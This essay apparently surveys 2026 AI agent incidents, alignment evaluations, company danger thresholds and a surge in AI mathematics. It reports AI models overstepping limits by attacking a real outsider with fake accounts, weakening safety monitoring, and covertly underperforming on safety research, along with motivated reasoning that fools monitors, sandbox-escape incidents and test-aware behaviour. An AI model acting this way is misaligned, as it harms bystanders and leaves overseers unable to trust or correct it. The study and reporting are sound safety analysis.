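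AISI emphasises how poorly the model reasoned. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them most often, and all of them pointed towards a simulation. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. AISI calls this motivated reasoning and suspects that the motive was to finish the task.

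The two accounts are consistent, but one is more reassuring about oversight than the other. The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's statement that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident at Anthropic in which a transcript monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that relies on an agent's stated reasons is least reliable when the agent believes its own false reasoning.

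### What this does to the dispute

The replays are close to what Bensinger described. Mythos 5 could say what was wrong with the attack, and that knowledge did not stop it. The pattern wasn't unique to Mythos 5 either. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. (The result depends partly on the wording. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three Claude models showed a clear gap between answer and action.)

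But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stayed on its assigned task throughout, rather than pursuing a strange goal of its own. Anthropic called the fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty" in the service of that task. The model put too much weight on its instructions and too little on what the people who gave them would have assumed. Nobody tried to shut it down, so it also didn't resist correction in the way Barnett's critics feared most.

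The results also complicate the distinction between knowing and caring. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 the same question after each step of a replay, and it answered "simulated" more often as the task went on, though the evidence hadn't changed. Bensinger imagined a genie that knows the truth but doesn't care about it, but this model's view of the truth itself shifted towards whatever let it continue.

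Barnett could reply that this is a fault in one model and that training can fix it. AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to see how general the behaviour was. In each, a model gets stuck on a hacking exercise and could attack an uninvolved outsider instead.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
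| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor is weaker support for Barnett than it looks, because AISI can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 suspected in only 2% of runs that someone was testing its alignment, while the newer Claude models suspected this much more often. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were made up.

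The table's right-hand column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations would have gone further.

The replays also show why Herd's check might never happen. Among the models that continued the attack, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11–57% of runs. In the other runs, the agent had no doubts to raise with a person. A designer could instead require approval for every action that affects anyone outside the task, whether or not the agent sees a problem. That would depend less on the agent's judgement, but it would produce many more requests that people would approve without reading.

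### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from before the AISI test in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made that false. Believing false instructions is more excusable than inventing reasons to disbelieve the evidence. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found a similar bias towards calling targets simulated.

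OpenAI publishes its cases as "misalignment reports and notices". Fortune counted 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In two cases OpenAI described later that month, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have been trying to help, but they assumed far more permission than anyone had meant to give.

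An agent can also do less than its user wants without saying so. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz cites an OpenAI experiment with matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden requirements when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when it presented the work as safety research. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, saw no evidence that the model was acting strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that it found the tasks dubious and didn't want to refuse openly. If so, a clarifying question would have solved the problem, but the model didn't ask one, even though it can ask good questions.

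Most of these incidents happened during tests, but one happened in ordinary use. Anthropic describes how the maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind. Mythos 5 responded to a refusal in much the same way a few months later.

### Reading the user and reading the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards a model when a grader scores its work highly. The grader may be a program, a person or another model, and the model being trained seldom sees all the grading criteria. A model that can infer the rest will earn more reward. Inferring what a user wants takes the same skill, since both require working out unstated standards from a request and its context.

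What the user wants and what the grader rewards usually match, but not always. Someone who reports a failing test wants software that works, while the grader may check only that the test now passes. Only a model that understands people well can tell the difference, and it may have learned to satisfy the grader.

When a grader rewards what the user wants, good behaviour doesn't show whether the model is aiming to help the user or to score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two aims. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions followed the grader more often, so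 the training had made the model more inclined to seek a high score.

The study used one run of one model from 2025, and companies add safety training before they release a model. The model's beliefs about its grader were also artificial, and a model that has just learned an explicit fact about its grader may give that fact more weight than its own guess. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can push a model towards satisfying its grader, but not how far this has happened in released models.

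It still weakens Barnett's evidence somewhat. A model that follows intended instructions because graders reward it for doing so behaves just like one that follows them for the user's sake, until it meets a case that the grader can't see or would score wrongly. AISI similarly suspects that Mythos 5's training favoured models whose reasoning reached convenient conclusions, because those models finished more tasks. It calls its evidence indirect, since it knows little about how Anthropic trained the model.

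A small experiment on a newer model shows how hard it is to tell the two motives apart. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. Adding a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because the line revealed that it was being observed. But the line also implies that the model's conduct matters in this task, so the model may have correctly inferred what the user wanted. A tester could distinguish these explanations by stating that the user dislikes shortcuts without mentioning any measurement. peralice calls the findings very tentative and has since become less sure of the more alarming reading.

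### The Genie coefficient

The day before AISI's incident began, the security expert Bruce Schneier posted *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), an essay he wrote with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan. It proposes measuring the gap between what a user asked for, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the AI did. The measure's name is adapted from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

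Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure. In a Dionysus failure, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, the AI does the wrong thing because it takes the request too literally, such as changing the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. In a golem failure, the AI pursues the right goal but causes harm along the way, such as breaking into an airline's database when asked to book a sold-out flight. A single task can involve both, as when Mythos 5 misjudged what the exercise included and then harmed a stranger while pursuing the right piece of data.

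Genie-like failures don't include plain mistakes, such as an AI delivering second-quarter figures instead of third-quarter ones. They also don't include attacks in which outsiders trick the AI.

The essay describes how a test should work, without giving a formula. Testers would give agents real tools in a walled-off copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that no agent can complete honestly. They would also put the same request in different contexts that call for different actions. People would judge the results by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Testers would score the two kinds of failure both separately and together, weight each failure by the harm it would do, and base the score on an agent's worst behaviour instead of its best. They would run each model in several harnesses, since Schneier and Raghavan regard genie behaviour as a property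 of the model and its harness together.

They add that nobody should read the score by itself, because an agent could get a perfect one by stalling, refusing or asking endless questions. The table illustrates this with invented figures for three agents given 100 tasks each. An agent gains 10 points for each task done as intended and loses 2 for each question, 20 for each Dionysus failure and 500 for each golem failure.

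| Agent | Done as intended | Questions | Dionysus failures | Golem failures | Points lost to genie failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only asks | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Asks when it matters | 90 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 60 | 780 |
| Never asks | 96 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 560 | 400 |

The agent that only asks is useless despite its perfect genie score. The agent that never asks finishes the most work and would win an ordinary benchmark. It has four failures, only one more than the agent that asks when it matters, so the result depends on the weights someone chooses for each kind of failure. If a golem failure took off only 100 points, the agent that never asks would come out ahead with 800.

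The reasonable-person standard is also hard to apply, because people differ about what counts as reasonable in their own field, and judges would already know about the harm when deciding whether the agent should have foreseen it. Realistic tests are risky too. In AISI's exercise, which was meant to be realistic, the agents reached real people. If testers make the copy of the world less convincing to reduce this risk, more models will notice that it is a copy.

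Still, the proposal fills a gap in the clarification sign. Testers usually measure whether a model's questions and guesses match what the user meant. By that standard, Mythos 5 did well in the replays whenever it correctly answered that the attack was out of scope. But it failed the fourth part of the sign, which is acting on that understanding, and only a test that measures what the agent does to everyone else would have caught the failure.

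### Incidents as warning signs

An agent that creates fake people to pressure a stranger is alarming whether or not that was difficult to do, whereas sceptics can respond to a model passing a hard exam by saying that the exam was easier than it looked. Unlike tests of ability, incidents also show what models do, not just what they could do.

Counting incidents is much less informative. The number of publicly known incidents is roughly the number of tasks agents do, times the rate of harm per task, times the share of incidents that someone finds and discloses. If agents do ten times as many tasks, the rate of harm halves, and companies find and disclose twice as large a share of incidents, then known incidents rise tenfold even though each task has become safer.

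The share of such incidents that people find has clearly changed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it discovered in August while collecting files for METR. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. It is reassuring that such cases are so rare in Anthropic's own records, but a warning sign that takes seven months to notice leaves much less time to act. Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to publish. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report quoted essentially none of the agents' reasoning, unlike a separate report from METR.

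Similar-looking incidents can have different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the summer's cases as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its agents deliberately. Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. On this view, a run of incidents is as much evidence of careless testing as it is evidence about AI.

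Incidents also don't reliably track ability. In a separate analysis of its hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The institute concludes that the details of training matter a lot. So an incident is fairly good evidence that a particular model is unsafe to leave unsupervised, but poor evidence about how close transformative AI is. Roughly the opposite is true of ability tests, which are better evidence about how close transformative AI is than about whether a particular model is safe to leave unsupervised.

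AISI's 100 scenarios combine the two by turning an incident into a test that anyone with access can repeat on each new model. This fixes the number of tasks and catches failed attempts. Attempts are more useful to count than successes, because practical obstacles stopped some models that showed little sign of restraint, and those obstacles will stop fewer models as abilities grow. The weakness of a repeated test is that models increasingly recognise it as a test. Incidents in ordinary use, like the attack on the library maintainer, are harder to count, but a model is much less likely to mistake them for tests.

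## Danger thresholds written into company rules and proposed laws

Repeating a test can show that a model has become more dangerous, but nobody has to act on the result. Since 2023, AI companies have tried to require themselves to act by writing danger thresholds into their own rules. These thresholds work only if people can tell when a model has crossed one, which Anthropic found hard to do in 2026.

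### Where three companies draw the line

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The table paraphrases its thresholds and those in the equivalent policies from OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, April 2025) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025).

| Company | AI research | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation | Lower level: significant help for people with basic technical training. Higher level: a substitute for the rare experts that a new kind of weapon requires |
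| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research | High: meaningful help for novices in making known threats. Critical: help for experts in making dangerous new ones, or doing the whole job without people |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress much faster, for example twice as fast, or could replace any team working on AI | Enough help for groups with modest resources to add severe expected harm |

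To assess models' abilities in biology, the companies mostly rely on knowledge tests, expert reviewers and trials in which people attempt part of the work with a model's help. Google DeepMind also sets alert levels below its thresholds, so that its tests should flag a model before it becomes dangerous. To assess models' abilities in AI research, the companies use coding and research tasks, surveys of their own staff, and how fast successive models improve.

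Anthropic's speed criterion is the most exact of these. It requires that the company "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend look likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling what each researcher gets done might not double the rate of progress, because experiments also need computing power, which faster researchers don't create.

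### How Anthropic's AI research threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research but had one for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 the company reduced that threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, and added a threshold for systems that can "significantly advance AI development". It also stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead had to argue that each model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's reason was that fixed tests can miss new risks and its best tests kept changing. The change is sensible, although it is easier to dispute an argument than a test score.

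In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper one if it dramatically sped up progress. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

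Part of the judgement rested on a survey asking staff how much the model helped them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The survey was small and its questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR also objected that research could speed up a great deal long before AI automated all of it.

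Anthropic revised the definition twice more. In April it specified that the rate of progress in AI capabilities had to double, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that offsetting a slowdown would not count. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, but AI keeps it at the old speed, then progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI but has not accelerated. Anthropic also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

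By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. The remaining evidence was the trend in an internal index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, and the views of the people doing the research. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less conviction.

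### An estimate just below two

In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

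METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again.)

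Toby Ord disputed the reading of the test scores, arguing that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that allowing for this jump leaves a speed-up of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted. If he is right, outsiders have to trust METR about the rest. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this drawback in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

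| Estimate | Period | Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | To mid-July 2026 | Below 2 |
| METR, from the private version | To mid-July 2026 | 1.97 |
| METR's investigation | October 2026 | About 2 (perhaps 1.3 to 3) |
| Ord's reading of the test scores | October 2026 | About 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) |

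Anthropic judged in its system card of 9 November that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had refitted its trend 100 times with variations, and 32 of the fits reached a factor of two, so it could not rule out that the model had met the threshold.

The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Eight days earlier, it had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card and the prospectus are consistent because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's direction, but someone who read only the card would have misjudged how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

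The dispute arises partly from how Anthropic wrote the rule. AI research is not meaningfully different at a factor of 2.0 than at 1.9, and the uncertainty in every estimate is much larger than that gap. Anthropic specified the factor but not how sure it had to be that the factor had been reached. If the rule had called for a response at a one-in-ten chance of a doubling, the figures in the system card would have been enough to trigger it.

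Letting the company act on expectations gives it more lead time. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But as Zinner points out, the forecasts behind the November decision are largely secret. Anthropic hasn't specified which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them.

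### What Anthropic has to do now

Under the older policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. This was a precaution, as Anthropic had no proof that the model had crossed the threshold. The rules were already changing by then. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had promised in 2023 to have warning-sign tests for the following level ready by that point, but did not have them.

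Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped the pledge to stop training when safety lagged far behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

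At the AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, pursue ambitious security research, and regularly assess whether its models behave as intended. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even its chief executive could not misuse the models and that top-tier states could not steal them. Anthropic commits to this standard only if it has a clear lead over its rivals, in which case it promises to delay development until it can make such an argument. If all of those rivals have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, and to delay until it does.

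One duty does follow automatically. If Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report covering a "highly capable" model, an outside reviewer must see the full version. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes it crosses the research threshold. The November determination was based on models that don't exist yet or that nobody outside the company has seen, so even this duty may not apply to any released model. By 12 November, Anthropic had told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications".

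Safeguards can also fail after a threshold has triggered them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its filters for chemical and biological requests.

### The biology decision on Mythos 5.2

In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biological threshold, which concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches that threshold if it can replace a specialist whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred people.

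Anthropic gave participants research problems to work on with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours. One was about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another was about rare-earth elements. In two groups of 16 people, 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited loosely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small variations.

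Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. Anthropic gathers many numbers, each a little higher than last time, and then makes a judgement. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold models back, and isn't convinced that this method would give advance warning.

A calculation shows why the worry is reasonable. Suppose a project has five steps, and a team using the model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four steps but only a 5% chance at the fifth. The project has about a 3% chance of success (0.9⁴ × 0.05). Perfecting the four good steps would raise this only to 5%, while improving the weak step to 50% would raise it to 33%. A series of models could therefore get steadily better at most of the steps, with little change in the danger, until one model or one clever user fixes the weak step.

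Feasibility is therefore the best number to watch, because it is still low. Anthropic could announce beforehand that a score of, say, 6 out of 10 would count as crossing the threshold. It would sometimes be wrong, but outsiders could check whether it had kept to the rule. The AI research threshold has such a number and Anthropic still struggled with it, but there it had trouble measuring a steady rise, whereas in biology the fear is of a sudden rise.

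### Why no threshold mentions clarifying questions

Holden Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, proposed a way to choose such thresholds in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). Once a model has a tripwire ability, its developer must have particular protections in place or hold the model back. Karnofsky looked for abilities that meet roughly five conditions.

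- There is a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm that society doesn't already face.
- The harm could be very large.
- Preventing it would take difficult measures, which people need to plan beforehand.
- The description is clear enough to build tests from.
- The ability could arrive fairly soon.

Help with biological weapons fits all five, but the clarification sign clearly fits only the last. A model that understands an unclear request harms nobody by understanding it, and the amount of damage depends on what people then hand over to the model. A bank might need better locks once a model can pick them, but it is hard to name a protection that becomes necessary once a model can work out which Friday meeting its user means. Earlier experiments showed that this ability can be tested once someone has chosen a success rate and a set of requests.

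Companies want their models to understand customers, so a rule that imposed burdens on models with this ability would give them a reason to hide it or test it badly. Mowshowitz similarly suggests that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay under the research threshold of a factor of two. The only evidence is that an earlier version was stronger at AI research, which could have an innocent explanation.

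Anthropic's thresholds don't cover a model's ability to work out what a user means, and neither do the categories in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation covers the most closely related ability, since a model needs an accurate picture of a person both to help them and to manipulate them.

Anthropic also has a threshold that depends partly on use. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. People would rely more on models that are usually right about what they want. The arrival of models that clarify what users want, and are usually right, could therefore be a reason to check how much unsupervised access models have, though it wouldn't be a threshold itself.

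Rules about how a model behaves come closer to this sign than rules about what it can do. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. Staying within a task includes respecting limits that nobody wrote down. Agents did worst on such limits in *AM-Bench*, and Mythos 5 failed to respect them in the British test. OpenAI therefore held back a model partly because it failed to act on what people meant, though no company is known to have held one back because it was good at doing so.

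### Turning the rules into law

Anthropic says it can't follow the strictest rules alone, so it has asked for laws. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require the leading developers to assess risks, admit outside testers and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

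Nobody knows how much time any of the warning signs discussed so far would leave, but a legally required waiting period could guarantee a minimum. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days), so a wait of 60 to 90 days would be about long enough for one such inquiry, if the evaluators had access from the first day. That would leave little time to act on the findings. Somebody would also have to decide which models are "much stronger", and the argument over 1.88 and 2 suggests that this decision would be disputed.

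David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term means that an industry shapes rules to suit itself, often because large companies can bear burdens that small ones can't. The objection has some merit, since a company that has just taken the lead gains if everyone behind it has to slow down. But the waiting period would mainly affect the few developers that can build a much stronger model, including Anthropic. The objection applies more to the requirements for inside evaluators and risk assessments, unless the law exempts smaller developers. Anthropic's motives also don't settle whether the government should have these powers. Someone who distrusts the company has a reason to want them, because Anthropic currently decides for itself whether it has crossed its own danger threshold.

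### Whether a clear warning will come in time

All these rules depend on danger becoming apparent while there is still time to respond. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, debated whether it would in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in April 2025.

Narayanan expected plenty of warning because AI has to learn much of what it needs from real work in real organisations. That takes time, since people are reluctant to be test subjects where mistakes do damage. Societies can also make progress more gradual by measuring the right things and by meeting weak versions of a problem first, which prepares them for stronger ones. If no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured enough. Narayanan also argued that, politically, asking for drastic measures against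 a danger with no measurable signs has the same form as asking people to prepare for aliens who might land tomorrow.

Cotra feared that companies would put most of their effort into using AI to improve AI and neglect ordinary products until later. The public would then see unimpressive assistants for a few years, followed suddenly by many very capable systems. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not be reassuring, because the first serious harm could come from the least cautious users.

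Cotra pressed Narayanan with a hypothetical trial showing that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have given warning, and preferred tighter checks on the sale of laboratory materials. But Narayanan could see a case for some version of a pause if the evidence were compelling and freely available models lagged behind. So they disagreed more about whether a clear warning would come than about how to respond to one.

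They also agreed on what to look for. Cotra imagined seeing inside the companies and finding AI systems leading teams, making purchases and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and supported rules that would let outsiders see it.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a partial version of that experiment, and the results partly support each side. As Cotra expected, the acceleration was much clearer in data on unreleased models than in public data, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra, who has since joined METR, read its report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The results also support Narayanan, because outsiders found the change by measuring it, and most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, with little fully autonomous research. METR also measured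 well-specified tasks, so messier work may not have sped up as much. However, the inquiry happened because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic chose what the public could read.

Cotra also asked about a general assistant, available within a year or two, that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. Narayanan replied that this would be a big shift. Such an assistant is close to the clarification sign, because it would have to get unclear requests right most of the time. Narayanan thought agents would need long practice in the real world to become that reliable. Cotra suspected that agents lacked only one or two abilities, above all noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and that reliability could follow quickly once they gained those abilities. If Cotra is right, the assistant could appear with little notice, and the change it signals would already have happened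 inside the companies.

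## The 2026 surge in mathematics and the dating of turning points

The 2026 turning point in mathematics is a useful case for asking how much warning such events give and how precisely people can date them afterwards. At the end of 2025, AI could earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and occasionally settle a minor open problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

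### How large the surge was

The best single measure of the surge comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 have been solved. In the six months to early December, 32 were solved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. At most 31 problems in 34 years is about 0.9 a year, so the new rate, equivalent to 64 a year, was at least 70 times the old average.

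Ranking problems by mentions avoids relying on anyone's opinion of their importance, but it measures fame, and famous problems aren't necessarily hard. AI companies also targeted famous problems, so the count probably overstates the share of problems solved across mathematics as a whole. Someone also has to decide when a problem is resolved. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a rival list that language models ranked by importance, marks 243 of its 500 entries as open with some special cases solved.

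Other counts give lower percentages. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, all from one unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The release covered 90 of ProofAtlas's 500 problems, or 18%. These figures should be lower than djbinder's, because they describe one company's release and djbinder counted everyone's results over six months, but they are still too high to be compatible with the old pace.

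djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI was mainly good at counterexamples. Some people had suspected this because a single odd object can refute a general claim and a machine can search through many. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the results people had achieved over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues' figure for the October release is similar, at 78 of 372 (21%).

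In Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's terms, this looks like narrowly transformative AI, which permanently changes one domain. Once a theorem is proven, mathematicians can't go back to not knowing the answer. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, the 2022 Fields medalist, found that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public had been solved overnight. A younger researcher applying for jobs spent the next morning rewriting an obsolete research plan. Much less has changed outside mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expects the ideas behind them to have some eventually (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

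### Who named it in advance

Several people predicted the event, but nearly all expected it later. In 2000 Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, predicted that computers would revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century", after a short golden age in which they would do the routine work, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He was right about the event, but a hundred-year window is too wide to help anyone decide when to prepare.

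Terence Tao came closest to predicting what happened. In late 2025 he told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within the next few years, including a few high-profile ones. The sweep began within months. Yet Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* reports that Tao predicted in October 2026 that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that AI proved it within a few weeks. Tao foresaw the general shape of the change but misjudged its next step by more than two decades, even though the change was already under way.

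Other close observers had similar trouble. Early in 2026, Epoch AI launched *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, and said AI would likely soon solve something no human had. In January, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that models were at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto Romero's *The Month AI Conquered Math* notes that this estimate was obsolete by May. In April, a month before the first famous result, David Bessis published *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), subtitled "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it".

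Even then, opinion moved slowly. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (Understanding AI) draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their main congress in July. A fair number still expected AI to keep complementing human talent. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected it to become "robustly superhuman" at their work very soon, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. After the October results, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quoted a mathematician who had considered one of them, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction".

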